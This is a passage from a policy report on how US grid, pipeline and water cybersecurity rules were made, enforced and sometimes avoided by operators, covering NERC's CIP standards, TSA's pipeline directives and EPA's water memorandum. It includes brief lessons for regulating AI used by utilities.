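In 2011 FERC approved a new NERC rule, section 321, for when the usual process fails to address a FERC directive. NERC's board can send the draft back with instructions. It can hold a technical conference and then another ballot, where 60 percent approval is enough. Or it can have a committee or NERC's managers prepare a standard that meets FERC's order.

The board first used this rule in August 2024. Solar farms, wind farms and batteries had been disconnecting during brief grid faults, and FERC wanted a standard requiring them to stay connected. The draft had failed several ballots, partly because voters disagreed about exemptions for existing equipment that would be very expensive to upgrade. NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024) announced a technical conference and one more ballot. After the conference, the drafting team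 revised the standard and it passed.

The board went further with a standard on preparing power plants for cold weather, which FERC required by March 27. NERC (2025) reported in January that the draft had won 44.54 percent approval in its latest ballot, below the required two-thirds. The board told a committee to prepare a new draft and seek public comments, then sent the standard to FERC without ballot approval, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard*.

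Section 321 applies only when FERC has issued a directive. Section 322, added in 2023, lets the board order a standard on its own initiative in extraordinary circumstances if the usual process fails. Utilities still strongly influence the content of standards, but they can no longer count on a ballot to block one indefinitely.

NERC is now changing its ordinary process for setting standards too. Membership of its voting body fell 15 percent between 2017 and 2024, and the segments for electricity customers are chronically short of members. A NERC task force also found that some voters opposed drafts because they had not read them. In February 2026 the board accepted plans for simpler ballots and a faster route for urgent standards, and NERC sought comments on the necessary rule changes in May and June (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*).

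The Western Interconnection Regional Advisory Body (WIRAB, 2026), which represents western states and provinces, supports the reforms but wants NERC to use the faster route sparingly, warning that less technical review could produce weaker standards. Its concern is reasonable, because a rule that suits one region's equipment may cause problems in another.

### Did the blackout force regulation?

One explanation of the 2005 law is that disaster forced Congress to regulate. Blackouts came before most of the important changes, including the founding of the council, the western agreements on fines and the law itself. The industry's agreed text had been available since 1999, but Congress enacted it only after the 2003 blackout, so industry support alone was evidently not enough.

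The other explanation is that the industry had already accepted binding rules, and the blackout only prompted Congress to act. NERC's board had called for mandatory compliance 11 years before the blackout, and by 1999 the main trade associations supported a specific legislative text. Congress did not have to design a system or overcome a united industry. The 1965 blackout, by contrast, came before any such agreement and led only to a voluntary council.

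The two explanations are compatible, because the blackout best explains when Congress acted and the earlier agreement best explains the law's content, including the industry's large role in writing the standards. Without an agreed text, Congress might have given FERC the power to write the rules itself or failed to pass anything, and one case isn't enough to tell which was more likely.

The industry's acceptance also had limits. Utilities had agreed to a system in which they would vote on the rules, but had not agreed to every rule. The vote on remote access and the dispute with FERC in 2010 both came after the law passed.

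Even with the law in place, some rules came only after serious harm. After cold weather disrupted the grid in 2011, NERC began work on a standard but dropped it when a committee ranked extreme weather as a low priority, and relied on voluntary guidelines instead. In 2019 a third of the generator owners and operators surveyed still had no provisions for winter weather. NERC had started work on a standard again after another cold spell in 2018, but did not submit its first cold-weather standards until June 2021, four months after a winter storm in Texas led to huge power cuts and hundreds of deaths.

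FERC has sometimes acted earlier, ordering standards for solar storms and supply-chain risks before either had caused a US blackout on the scale of the one in 2003. In March, FERC (2026) approved a CIP standard to reduce the risk of a coordinated cyberattack on many less important facilities, which could do much more damage than an attack on any one of them.

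## Why utilities complied with grid security rules and how some avoided them

The first CIP standards, from 2008, were legally binding, but each owner decided which of its equipment they covered, and many decided that they had nothing critical. NERC later replaced the owners' judgment with fixed thresholds. Some owners then had a reason to rearrange equipment or give up certain services to stay below the thresholds.

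### Letting owners decide what was critical

Under CIP-002, the standard on classification, an owner first listed its critical assets, meaning facilities such as control centers, substations and power plants whose loss would affect the grid's reliability. It then listed its critical cyber assets, the computers and devices associated with those facilities. The owner had to use a risk-based assessment but could design the method itself.

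The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Monitoring of Power Grid Cyber Security* (2011) reports that an owner that judged none of its assets critical was exempt from the remaining CIP standards. An owner that listed even one control center and its computers had to control access to them, install security patches, report incidents and plan for recovery. This gave owners a financial reason to leave borderline assets off the list. NERC did not begin its audits of the standard until July 2009.

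NERC asked owners which critical assets they had listed in the second half of 2008. In a letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, Assante (2009) reported that only 31 percent of the unaffiliated companies and public bodies that responded had named at least one critical asset, and 23 percent at least one critical cyber asset. Among generation owners and operators, 29 percent had named a critical asset, compared with just under 63 percent of transmission owners.

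Assante, then NERC's chief security officer, said part of this had an innocent explanation. Most of the smaller companies on NERC's registry owned nothing that deserved the highest priority, and the standards were meant to concentrate protection on the most important assets. But Assante suspected from the generation and transmission figures that owners had missed some critical assets. They seemed to have started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added to the list. Assante suggested that they instead treat every asset as critical until they could rule it out.

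Engineering habits may also have kept the lists short. Engineers design the grid to keep running after the loss of any single major component, so few assets look critical when considered one at a time. But an attacker who gets into a substation's computers could operate all its devices at once, perhaps at several substations, and misuse the equipment as well as disable it. An engineer who did not consider these possibilities could produce a short list in good faith, and nothing in the survey separates such lists from those of owners trying to avoid the rules.

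NERC asked owners to reconsider and planned to review many of those that had listed nothing. But by January 2011, FERC officials were telling the Inspector General that later filings had not improved much. Officials at both FERC and NERC believed owners were still under-reporting, though this was their judgment, not a count of missing assets.

An AI inventory could fail in the same way if each operator listed only the systems it considered critical. A utility might leave out a forecasting model because its staff could cope with one bad forecast, without considering that the same supplier's model could fail at many utilities on the same day. The European Union's AI Act also leaves some classification decisions to companies.

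### Fixed thresholds in versions 4 and 5

Version 4 of the CIP standards replaced the owner's assessment with bright-line criteria. The Office of Senator Markey reported that 31 investor-owned utilities answered a congressional question about the criteria. By early 2013, 16 of them had finished identifying their assets, and the other 15 expected to meet the deadline. Version 5 replaced version 4 before version 4 took effect, and became mandatory in 2016.

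Version 5 sorts computer systems on the grid into high, medium and low impact. Systems at the largest control centers are high impact. Systems at substations operating at 500 kilovolts or more are medium impact, as are some at power plants of at least 1,500 megawatts. Other computer systems on the bulk-power system are low impact, so an owner can no longer avoid the standards completely by deciding that nothing it has is critical.

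The duties for low-impact sites were light at first. Alrich (2017), a consultant who writes about the CIP standards, recalls that utilities preparing for version 5 had no requirement to control electronic access to these sites. The team working on version 6, which FERC approved in January 2016, was still writing that requirement.

Fixed thresholds are easier to audit than an owner's judgment, but they can be arbitrary. A 1,500-megawatt threshold treats plants of 1,490 and 1,510 megawatts differently, though they matter about equally to the grid. Thresholds for individual sites can also miss the danger of an attack on many small sites at once, which is the subject of FERC's March 2026 standard.

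### Mandatory and voluntary measures against Stuxnet

A 2013 survey compared how utilities responded to mandatory and voluntary measures against the same threat. That January, Representatives Edward Markey and Henry Waxman wrote to more than 150 large grid owners and asked, among other things, about Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial equipment. NERC had recommended 12 measures against the worm, and five had become mandatory.

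| Type of owner | Met the five mandatory measures | Took most or all of the seven voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utilities | 41 of 45 (91%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| City-owned utilities and cooperatives | 25 of 30 (83%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Federal bodies | 8 of 10 (80%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |

Investor-owned utilities had the highest rate of compliance with the mandatory measures and the lowest with the voluntary ones. Given the incentive gap, this is the expected result for companies that answer to shareholders, but the samples are small and the survey relied on the utilities' own answers, with no inspection of their equipment.

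Many utilities also skipped the question about voluntary Stuxnet measures. The survey received replies from 54 investor-owned utilities, 47 city-owned utilities and cooperatives, and 11 or 12 federal bodies (the survey report gives both numbers), but only 19 of the investor-owned utilities answered that question.

Because some respondents skipped the voluntary question, the survey is good evidence of a gap between mandatory and voluntary measures only for investor-owned utilities. Suppose that everyone who answered the voluntary question had also answered the mandatory one, and that everyone who skipped the voluntary question had taken the voluntary measures. The voluntary rate for investor-owned utilities would rise to 30 of 45, or 67 percent, still well below the mandatory rate of 91 percent. For city-owned utilities and cooperatives, it would rise to 25 of 30, the same as the mandatory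 rate. Among federal bodies, the gap would shrink to one respondent.

The 21 percent figure also leaves out partial efforts. Of the 19 investor-owned utilities, only six said they had taken none of the voluntary measures. Seven gave answers such as "some" or "as applicable", and two gave a specific number. The Office of Senator Markey stated that most utilities that answered had taken none of NERC's voluntary measures on Stuxnet and two other threats. Its notes do not support this for Stuxnet, since only ten of the 36 respondents said they had taken none of those measures.

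The law may not explain the whole gap, because the mandatory measures differed from the voluntary ones. Utilities might have found the five mandatory measures cheaper or more useful. Seven of 13 investor-owned utilities said they had taken most or all of the voluntary measures against another threat, Aurora, in which an attacker damages a generator by forcing it out of step with the grid. Government researchers had demonstrated this attack. Utilities may do more voluntarily when they can see that an attack would wreck their own equipment.

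Markey had sponsored the bill to give FERC emergency powers over the grid, and the survey was meant to inform the debate over it. Even so, the results for investor-owned utilities suggest that making a measure mandatory greatly increases the number of companies that adopt it, or at least say they have.

### Audits, settlements and fines

Almost all enforcement cases, whether they begin with an audit or a company's own report, end in a settlement. By 2025, NERC had handled ten or fewer contested cases, according to First and Faugust. FERC had reviewed the facts of only one penalty from scratch, a $52,000 fine that it upheld in 2015.

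The law requires a penalty to be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and to take into account the company's efforts to fix it promptly. A company that finds its own mistake therefore has a reason to correct it quickly. Most penalties have been far below the daily cap.

At first, the regional bodies treated small violations much like large ones. They audited companies of all sizes against the same applicable standards, and FERC wanted a detailed record of every case. A minor violation with no fine could require a settlement agreement, another document restating its terms, the original audit report, a plan for fixing the problem and proof that the company had carried out the plan. Companies and auditors reported more than 1,200 violations of NERC's reliability standards in 2008, and a backlog of cases soon built up.

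In October 2009 NERC tried to clear many of the older and less serious cases with a single filing. It covered 564 proposed penalties against 140 companies and public bodies, and 541 of them were zero. The other 23 ranged from $1,000 to $15,000 and totaled $91,000, which averages about $161 per violation across the whole filing. NERC had chosen cases that posed no serious risk, so the filing does not show how it would have punished a dangerous failure. But a utility comparing the cost of a safeguard with the fine for a minor violation would have had little reason to buy the safeguard.

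Larger fines came later. In January 2019 NERC filed a settlement with a $10 million penalty, then its largest for CIP violations. NERC did not name the company, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy. The settlement covered 127 violations, an average of about $79,000 each.

People who work with the rules disagree about the effect of such fines. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, a study by Sahin, Sahin and colleagues led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, draws on interviews with 22 professionals who had written, applied or audited the CIP standards. One recalled that the Duke fine "definitely got the industry's attention". Seventeen of the 22 considered financial penalties essential, but 12 thought existing penalties were too weak to make companies comply. Seven said the effect depended on the company's size, and one of them thought that large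 utilities with "deeper pockets" might care less.

Besides any fine, a company that violates a rule has to assemble evidence, fix the problem and show that it has done so. NERC also normally publishes the violation, though it can withhold details that would help an attacker. One of the professionals compared an audit to a legal proceeding in which a careless answer could mislead the auditor. Utilities may comply partly to avoid this process, even when they expect a small fine or none.

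### Concentrating on serious risks

The 2009 backlog led FERC to accept shorter records for less serious violations, which it compared to parking and speeding tickets. NERC went further in 2011 with a program called Find, Fix, Track and Report. A company that had already fixed a minimal-risk violation could have it recorded briefly in a spreadsheet, without a penalty. NERC submitted 117 such cases to start the program. FERC approved it in 2012 and later extended it to some moderate-risk violations.

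The program did not speed up cases much at first. The average age of an open violation fell from 11.9 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013. FERC also said it was difficult to tell how much the program directly benefited reliability.

In 2014 NERC proposed to take risk into account throughout its compliance work. Regional bodies would assess each company's risks and choose what to audit accordingly. They would record and correct minimal-risk problems without starting a formal enforcement case. Some companies could log these problems themselves instead of reporting each one separately.

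FERC approved most of this in 2015 on two conditions. NERC had to publish the minor violations, and the regional bodies had to review a company's internal controls before letting it keep its own log. Without that review, a company with poor controls could have used the log to hide its failures, or might not have noticed them at all.

FERC has since blocked several attempts to loosen the system further. In 2017 it rejected a proposal to stop publishing the violations that companies logged themselves. In 2022 it refused to drop the minimum audit frequency for the organizations that run the transmission system and keep supply and demand in balance. NERC had called fixed intervals "arbitrary", but FERC said the law required rigorous audits. It also refused to let companies stop reporting the problems in their logs.

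A similar arrangement might work for changes to AI models. A utility whose supplier updates a model every week will sometimes fail to record a change properly, and a full enforcement case for each mistake would waste time. An examiner could first check how the utility controls changes, then let it log small errors while still requiring full reports of dangerous ones. NERC has also proposed a period after some new standards take effect in which companies could discuss early difficulties without fear of being found in violation. Such a period might help with a first AI standard if it had a fixed end.

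### Keeping equipment outside the rules

Critics have accused utilities of arranging their equipment to avoid the CIP standards. The accusations concern communication links, large power plants and the generators that restart the grid after a blackout. There is good evidence that the rules gave utilities reasons to do this, but much less evidence that particular utilities did.

A routable connection labels data with addresses so that it can travel across many networks, as internet traffic does, while a traditional serial link carries data over a direct line between devices. Early CIP standards largely covered equipment with routable or dial-up connections, and several duties in version 5 apply to a medium-impact system only if outsiders can reach it through a routable connection. A utility could therefore hope to avoid those duties by keeping an old serial link or replacing a newer routable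 link with a serial one.

According to Alrich, there was a lot of discussion among utilities in 2014 and 2015 about whether they could avoid the version 5 duties by using a device that converts a routable connection to a serial one. NERC and the regional bodies made it fairly clear that conversion alone would not work, though the wording of the definition left the question open. Alrich (2014) pointed out that NERC had taken a similar position in its 2010 guideline, under which a serial device could still be covered if a routable connection was used to communicate with the outside. Neither account identifies a utility that converted its links to avoid the rules.

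Some of the incentive to avoid the rules remains. In NERC's *Summary Response to Comments* (2025), a team revising the classification standard confirmed that serial communications do not require an owner to set up an electronic security perimeter, the controlled boundary that the standards require around some networks. Verve Industrial, a security vendor, claims that many utilities avoid some configuration work on serial devices because the connection needed to update them might subject the utilities to more requirements. If so, the rule discourages a useful security practice, but Verve gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the subject.

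A utility may keep a serial link for security rather than to avoid responsibility. An attacker elsewhere on a network cannot directly address a device that has no network connection, so the older link may be safer. The benefit is smaller if the link runs to a networked converter, because an attacker who controls the converter may be able to send commands through it. An inspector would have to check the whole path to the device to tell whether the utility had removed a risk.

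The second accusation concerns plants above the 1,500-megawatt threshold. Joe Weiss, an engineer and longtime critic of the standards, wrote in Control Global's *The NERC CIPs continue to expose the grid to significant cyber vulnerabilities* (2016) that NERC had given utilities a justification for "playing games" to exclude such plants, but he did not name any.

The criteria make this possible. A computer system at a large plant is medium impact under the generation threshold only if it could quickly disrupt units totaling at least 1,500 megawatts. At a hypothetical plant with four 500-megawatt units, a single system controlling all four could affect 2,000 megawatts and would be medium impact. If the owner gave each unit a separate system, each system could affect only 500 megawatts, and all four might be low impact.

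Splitting the controls may also make the plant safer, because an attacker who breaks into one system can no longer stop all four units. But if the systems share passwords or a supplier's remote connection, the attacker may still be able to reach all four, and the owner has fewer duties to protect them.

### Blackstart generators

Blackstart generators can start without power from the grid, so operators use them to restart other plants after a large blackout. Owners usually provide this service voluntarily or under contract, and some could stop if it became too expensive.

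This possibility influenced version 5, which did not require blackstart generators to be classified as high or medium impact. NERC said that their owners "might elect to remove those services to avoid higher compliance costs", according to Protect Our Power's *Will there be Sufficient Blackstart Resources*. The concession was a difficult choice because it was meant to reduce the risk of losing these generators but left them less protected, and they matter most when the rest of the system has failed.

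Owners who threatened to withdraw may not have done so. FERC staff, working with NERC and the regional bodies, studied blackstart generators at nine companies and other grid organizations for a 2018 report. Some of the nine had lost blackstart generators to retirement over the previous decade, but all still had enough for their restoration plans. Participants said that environmental and other regulations from around the start of that decade might have affected blackstart generators, but this does not establish that the CIP standards caused any of the retirements. The study team chose the nine from volunteers, partly for their experience with changes to blackstart generators, so the sample does not show how common such losses were.

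Utilities can also try to weaken a rule while it is being drafted, which doesn't require breaking any law or hiding any equipment. One person interviewed by Sahin and colleagues said that people from small utilities had joined drafting teams purely to keep low-impact equipment out of a standard. Four of the 22 professionals interviewed raised such conflicts of interest. They were describing their own impressions of colleagues, and a small utility may honestly believe that a duty would cost more than it is worth.

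These cases suggest that an AI standard should not depend too heavily on a single technical feature. If a rule applied only to AI that sends commands automatically, a utility could avoid it by having an operator press a button to send each command. That would be a safeguard if the operator had time to check each command, but not if the operator pressed the button hundreds of times a day without checking.

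### Paperwork, inconsistent audits and old rules

All 22 professionals in the Georgia Tech study agreed that the standards give the electricity sector a baseline of security. Their complaints were mostly about how the rules work in practice. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, industry email groups and personal contacts, and interviewed them between May and July 2024. Most had applied the standards at utilities, so the results lean toward the views of people who bear the burden of compliance.

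Everyone said preparing for an audit took a great deal of time. One described a company that spent about 2,000 hours collecting evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen said some utilities had to take staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare. Nine described rehearsals in which staff practiced answering auditors' questions, and one of the nine had played the "mean auditor". Ten thought the security value did not justify the work.

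The demand for perfect compliance adds to this work. Fourteen participants said that the standards allow no errors, even for tasks that a utility repeats thousands of times. One pointed out that a utility could be 99.9 percent effective and still be in violation. One such repeated task is checking sources of security patches, which a utility must do every 35 days. Another participant called this probably the biggest waste of time in the standards because suppliers often do not separate security patches from other updates.

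Participants also reported that audits depended too much on who conducted them. Sixteen said that some auditors had a background in office computing and did not understand operational technology, so utilities had to spend part of the audit teaching them. Some auditors helped utilities solve problems, while others played what one participant called "gotcha games". Twelve thought it promising to focus audits on the biggest risks, but this gives auditors more discretion, and six worried about how well they would use it. An auditor who does not understand how a power plant works may misjudge which of its weaknesses are dangerous.

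Outdated rules were another problem. Sixteen participants said that detailed instructions could lead to insecure practices if NERC did not update them often enough. The CIP standards require passwords of at least eight characters with a mix of character types, and one participant complained that this rules out passphrases, which are longer and simpler. Seventeen said the process for writing standards was slow because it depends on broad agreement. NERC can move faster when FERC orders it to, and eight participants noted that it had developed a recent standard on monitoring internal networks in about a year. One of them feared that, in moving faster, NERC had missed some of the difficulties the standard would cause.

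Rules that specify a result instead of the steps avoid some of these problems but cause others. The supply chain standard requires a utility to have a plan for managing risks from its suppliers, without specifying everything the plan must contain. Fourteen participants said such rules could be hard to follow. Seven said small utilities in particular needed step-by-step instructions because they lacked the staff to design their own solutions. One said a small utility wants NERC to "tell them exactly what to do", while a large one wants NERC to leave the method to its own experts.

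Incident reporting was the only other subject on which all 22 participants had the same complaint. Utilities must report attempts to compromise their systems, but participants found it unclear what counts as an attempt. One said there were hundreds or thousands a day, so a utility could either send many useless reports or send none. Eight said that utilities also hesitated to report because they did not trust the agencies or know what would happen afterward. A duty to report AI failures could easily create the same problem, since a model may make many small errors every day. With a clear test, such as whether the error interrupted service or forced staff to switch the system off, utilities would at least know when to report.

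### Did the rules make the grid more secure?

Early versions of the standards left out some common protections. The Inspector General found that they required passwords of only six characters, while FERC's own policy required 12, and did not require a limit on failed logins. The timetable also put some paperwork first. The largest grid organizations had to meet 13 of the 41 requirements by June 2008, including those for incident reporting and a recovery plan, but had until the following year to control access and protect against malicious software. A FERC official said the plan was to start with the requirements companies could most easily apply.

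Later versions filled some of the gaps, but a control that protects an office computer may cause trouble in a power plant. *Beyond the IT Checklist*, a George Mason University study (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026), cites a case in which strict limits on failed logins kept operators out of building controls during an emergency. The Inspector General had recommended the same kind of limit for the grid, but only "where feasible". A utility should know how its staff would regain control before it lets software lock them out.

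The most direct assessment of the CIP standards' effects comes from research by Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University, reported in *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure Risks* (Clark-Ginsberg, 2019). They concluded that the standards had reduced many cybersecurity risks to the grid but not all, and may sometimes have made risks worse. They still thought that imperfect regulation could improve how complex industries manage risk, because companies tend to neglect dangers that fall mainly on the public or lie far in the future.

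Weiss described an incident that shows how classifying assets can create a new risk. Staff at an unnamed industry organization installed a firewall update on equipment that the CIP standards did not class as a critical cyber asset, so the organization's procedures required less advance notice and review than for a critical one. The update cut communications with several other organizations for more than 30 minutes, and an internal investigation concluded that the late notice had probably made the disruption worse. Because the staff had followed their procedure, an auditor checking only for compliance might have found nothing wrong.

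The George Mason study found a similar emphasis on preparation and paperwork in US cyber policy more widely. It sorted 292 policy documents from 2000 to 2025 by what they required and when the duty applied, and identified 125 requirements for systems that control physical equipment. Of these, 68 concerned preparing for trouble, 46 concerned withstanding an attack or failure, and only eight concerned recovery. Seven of those eight were about notifying or coordinating with others, so they did not require the equipment to return to a safe state.

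These counts do not show whether the CIP standards worked, because the study measures what policies require, not what happens at companies that follow them. Its collection also leans heavily toward defense documents, and the study does not analyze the CIP standards separately. The finding is more useful as a warning about how to write rules. If a rule requires a manual fallback for an AI system, operators could satisfy it with a document describing one, unless an examiner also asks to see the staff run the equipment without the AI.

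The number of attacks would not show whether the rules improved security either. No utility in the 2013 survey reported damage to its computer systems from a cyberattack, but many did not answer, and serious attacks on the grid are rare enough that a period without one may be luck. More reported violations could mean that security has become worse or that auditors and utilities have become better at finding problems. FERC has repeatedly asked NERC for evidence that its enforcement improves reliability, such as faster detection and repair of violations. In 2024, 17 years after enforcement of the first reliability standards began, FERC directed NERC to develop a fuller set of measures of the enforcement program's performance.

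## Pipelines and water: security rules made under existing powers

The grid standards needed an act of Congress, but two other agencies tried the quicker route of imposing security duties under their existing powers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has had binding cybersecurity rules for major pipelines since 2021. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states in March 2023 to check the cybersecurity of their water systems, but withdrew the instruction that October.

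### The Colonial Pipeline attack

A law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, made TSA responsible for the security of pipelines as well as aircraft. For years, TSA offered pipeline companies only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. It did not track who adopted them, and critics complained that they were unenforceable and that companies applied them unevenly, according to the Congressional Research Service. TSA had urged Colonial Pipeline, which runs the country's largest fuel pipeline, to take part in a security assessment, but could not require it to do so.

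In May 2021 criminals infected Colonial Pipeline's business computers with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company feared that the infection would spread to the equipment controlling the pipeline, so it shut down all 5,500 miles for nearly a week. It also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The precautionary shutdown caused shortages of gasoline and jet fuel on the East Coast, which is a good argument for requiring operators to practice running with part of their network switched off.

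TSA began issuing mandatory directives the same month. It could move this fast because its statute lets it issue security directives in an emergency without first publishing a draft for comment. The first two directives required operators of critical pipelines to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents, assess their weaknesses and adopt specific defenses.

### Why operators objected

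The second directive, issued in July 2021, contained most of the detailed instructions. Operators said TSA had set impossible deadlines without considering how pipelines work. A company can reset an office password in minutes, but updating a device that controls pumps or valves may disrupt the flow of fuel. TSA replaced the directive a year later, after negotiating with the industry. Dempsey compares the two versions.

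| Subject | July 2021 directive | July 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Some measures applied to every system | Critical cyber systems, whose compromise could disrupt operations |
| Passwords | Reset all of them by fixed dates, within about a month for office systems and four months for operational technology | Set a schedule for resets, and document other protections where a password will stay the same |
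| Software patches | Install all of them within 30 days | Rank them by risk, starting with flaws that attackers are known to exploit |
| Malicious software | Scan every week | Monitor continuously |

The revision also dropped a requirement to let only pre-approved programs run. But Dempsey thinks the rules on collecting and analyzing activity logs became stronger, and a company that could not safely patch a device had to reduce the risk in some other way. SecurityWeek reported that a later update required operators to test at least two objectives of their incident response plans each year.

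Limiting the rules to critical systems could tempt operators to list too few, as many utilities seem to have done under the first CIP standards. TSA has some protection against this because it must approve each operator's plan. But Dempsey points out that the revision did not specifically require an asset inventory, which would have made omissions easier to spot.

An AI system that controls a pipeline's pumps would probably count as a critical cyber system. The operator would then have to control access to it and keep it patched, but not test whether the AI makes good decisions, because the directive is about intruders.

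### A permanent rule still pending

TSA has kept the directives in force by revising and extending them. In November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, for about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, including 115 pipeline operators. Pipeline operators and the higher-risk railroads would need a TSA-approved program that included a yearly security evaluation, a plan for putting defenses in place, and a schedule of assessments. Any outside assessors would have to be independent. Operators would also have to report cyber incidents within 24 hours.

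TSA estimated the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. That averages about $730,000 a year for each covered operator, although bus companies would pay much less because they would mainly have to report incidents.

The comment period closed in February 2025. TSA had not issued the final rule by June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay it or narrow its scope. In the meantime, the duties continue under the directives. According to PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026), a company that TSA designates as critical must still submit a cybersecurity plan for approval.

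A permanent rule would be harder to undo than a directive, which TSA can let expire. To repeal a final rule, TSA would generally have to propose the repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court.

### Adding cybersecurity to water inspections

States inspect public water systems about every three years in what are called sanitary surveys. Inspectors look at the water source, treatment equipment, pumps and storage tanks, and at how well staff run them. On March 3, 2023, EPA issued a memorandum stating that existing regulations required these inspections to cover the cybersecurity of operational technology.

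A state would have to judge whether the cybersecurity of any such technology was adequate for producing and distributing safe water. It would have to make the utility fix any significant deficiency, according to *EPA Releases Interpretative Memorandum Addressing Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys* (2023) from ASDWA, the association of state drinking water officials. A state could have utilities assess themselves and then review the results, do the evaluation itself, or use another state program, according to WaterISAC's *EPA Unveils Action Plan to Add Cyber Reviews to Sanitary Surveys* (2023).

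Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court, and water associations joined them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025) describes two legal objections. The challengers' first objection was that EPA had created a new duty and called it an explanation of an existing rule. An agency can explain a rule without asking for comments, but it must usually publish a draft and take comments before creating a new duty. The second was that the Safe Drinking Water Act did not give EPA the power to expand the inspections in this way.

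EPA's reading had some logic, since a pump that a stranger can operate over the internet is hardly in safe working order. But inspectors who were used to checking wells and tanks would also have to judge passwords and network connections, which looks a lot like a new duty.

Several water associations and the US Conference of Mayors raised another procedural objection. According to Industrial Cyber's *Water sector set to ramp up PWS cybersecurity using sanitary surveys*, they asked EPA to withdraw the memorandum until the agency had complied with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how agencies collect information from the public.

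The court suspended the memorandum in July 2023 while it considered the case. EPA withdrew the memorandum on October 11, and *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023) cited the litigation as the reason. The court therefore never decided whether EPA's interpretation was lawful.

### What water utilities can afford

Utilities also objected that many of them lacked the money and skills to comply. The country has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which serve the same homes all year. About 81 percent of them serve 3,300 people or fewer, and these supply only 7.3 percent of the people served. Many cannot afford a security specialist. Some run old equipment that they could replace only by shutting off the water for a long time, and local officials are reluctant to raise rates to pay for improvements.

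Federal cybersecurity help has reached a small share of water and wastewater systems. Between 2023 and March 2024, EPA assessed the cybersecurity of 191 of them. Staff from about 3,000 attended its training over a somewhat longer period. Some critics doubted that EPA or the states knew enough about cybersecurity to judge a utility's defenses.

Larger utilities have done poorly even where the law is clear. GAO found no cybersecurity regulations specific to the water sector, but a 2018 statute requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their computers and other equipment and prepare an emergency plan. Every five years, they must certify to EPA that they have reviewed the assessment. They do not have to send EPA the assessment, partly because a national collection of utilities' weaknesses would be valuable to attackers. EPA said in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the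 systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic parts of this law. It did not say how many it had inspected or how it chose them, so the rate for all larger systems may be lower.

Attacks in the summer of 2026 exposed the same weaknesses. They began in late July and hit at least 30 water systems in 12 states (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). In Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, hackers shut down the control system for the treatment plant and well. Officials asked residents to save water until the system came back hours later. CISA later counted more than 100 systems targeted in July (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July*). Some utilities ran equipment by hand or told customers to boil their water.

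No major problem with drinking water safety had emerged by August 10. But the attackers had used well-known weaknesses, and a former CISA official told Willson that the missing protections were basic ones that experts had understood for decades.

That day Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would give EPA clear power to make utilities fix weaknesses it found and would require cybersecurity evaluations at large utilities. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate's environment committee, called the attacks "frightening" but said utilities needed more resources. The White House preferred cooperation, and in September a senior official presented a partnership in Texas as a national model (Geller, 2026, *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint*).

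### A NERC for water

The American Water Works Association (AWWA), one of the groups that had opposed EPA's memorandum, has its own plan for mandatory rules. AWWA says a report it commissioned in 2021 led it to propose a standards body for water. The body would be modeled on NERC, with EPA in FERC's role. Representative Rick Crawford, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced a bill to create it in 2024 and again in April 2025, as *H.R. 2594* (2025).

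The bill would have EPA certify a single independent organization with expertise in running water systems. The organization would write cybersecurity requirements for drinking water and wastewater systems serving 3,300 people or more, and EPA would approve them. Each utility would declare every year that it complied, and the organization or an outside assessor would check at least once every five years.

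EPA would have less control over the water organization's requirements than FERC has over grid standards. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but EPA would have to defer to the water organization's. If EPA rejected a requirement, it would have to recommend changes within 90 days. The organization could refuse them, and EPA could then either approve the original requirement or invite the organization to negotiate. EPA could order the organization to propose a requirement on a specific problem, but the bill doesn't let EPA write one itself.

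Penalties could reach $25,000 a day, about one-sixtieth of FERC's daily maximum. A violation lasting a year could still cost a town's water utility more than $9 million. The money would go to the organization for training and other support.

The Congressional Research Service raises doubts about copying the electric grid's regulatory model for water. A failure on one transmission line can spread across several states, while most water systems serve a single community. Electric utilities also spent decades developing voluntary standards before Congress made them binding. Water utilities would have less experience to draw on, and would have to pay for both the standards organization and the improvements it required.

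The size threshold is also a problem because it would leave out about four-fifths of community water systems, though the rest supply almost 93 percent of the people served. Setting a threshold is a sensible way to protect the most people with limited money, but the rules would probably not have covered Braham. Attackers who want to frighten people or find an easy target may prefer the systems that the rules leave out.

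The bill might also exclude many AI failures, because it defines a cybersecurity incident as a malicious act or suspicious event. If a faulty sensor caused an AI system to add too much chlorine, there would be no attacker, and the organization might have no power to set rules to prevent such errors.

Crawford's bill went to two House committees in April 2025. In 2026 AWWA was still asking Congress to consider it. Like the Water Cyber Shield Act, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

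### Can a rule require a result that nobody can measure?

The pipeline industry praised TSA's 2022 revision for being performance-based. A performance-based rule sets the result an operator must reach but, unlike a prescriptive rule, lets the operator choose the steps. Operators usually prefer this because they can use the cheapest method that suits their equipment.

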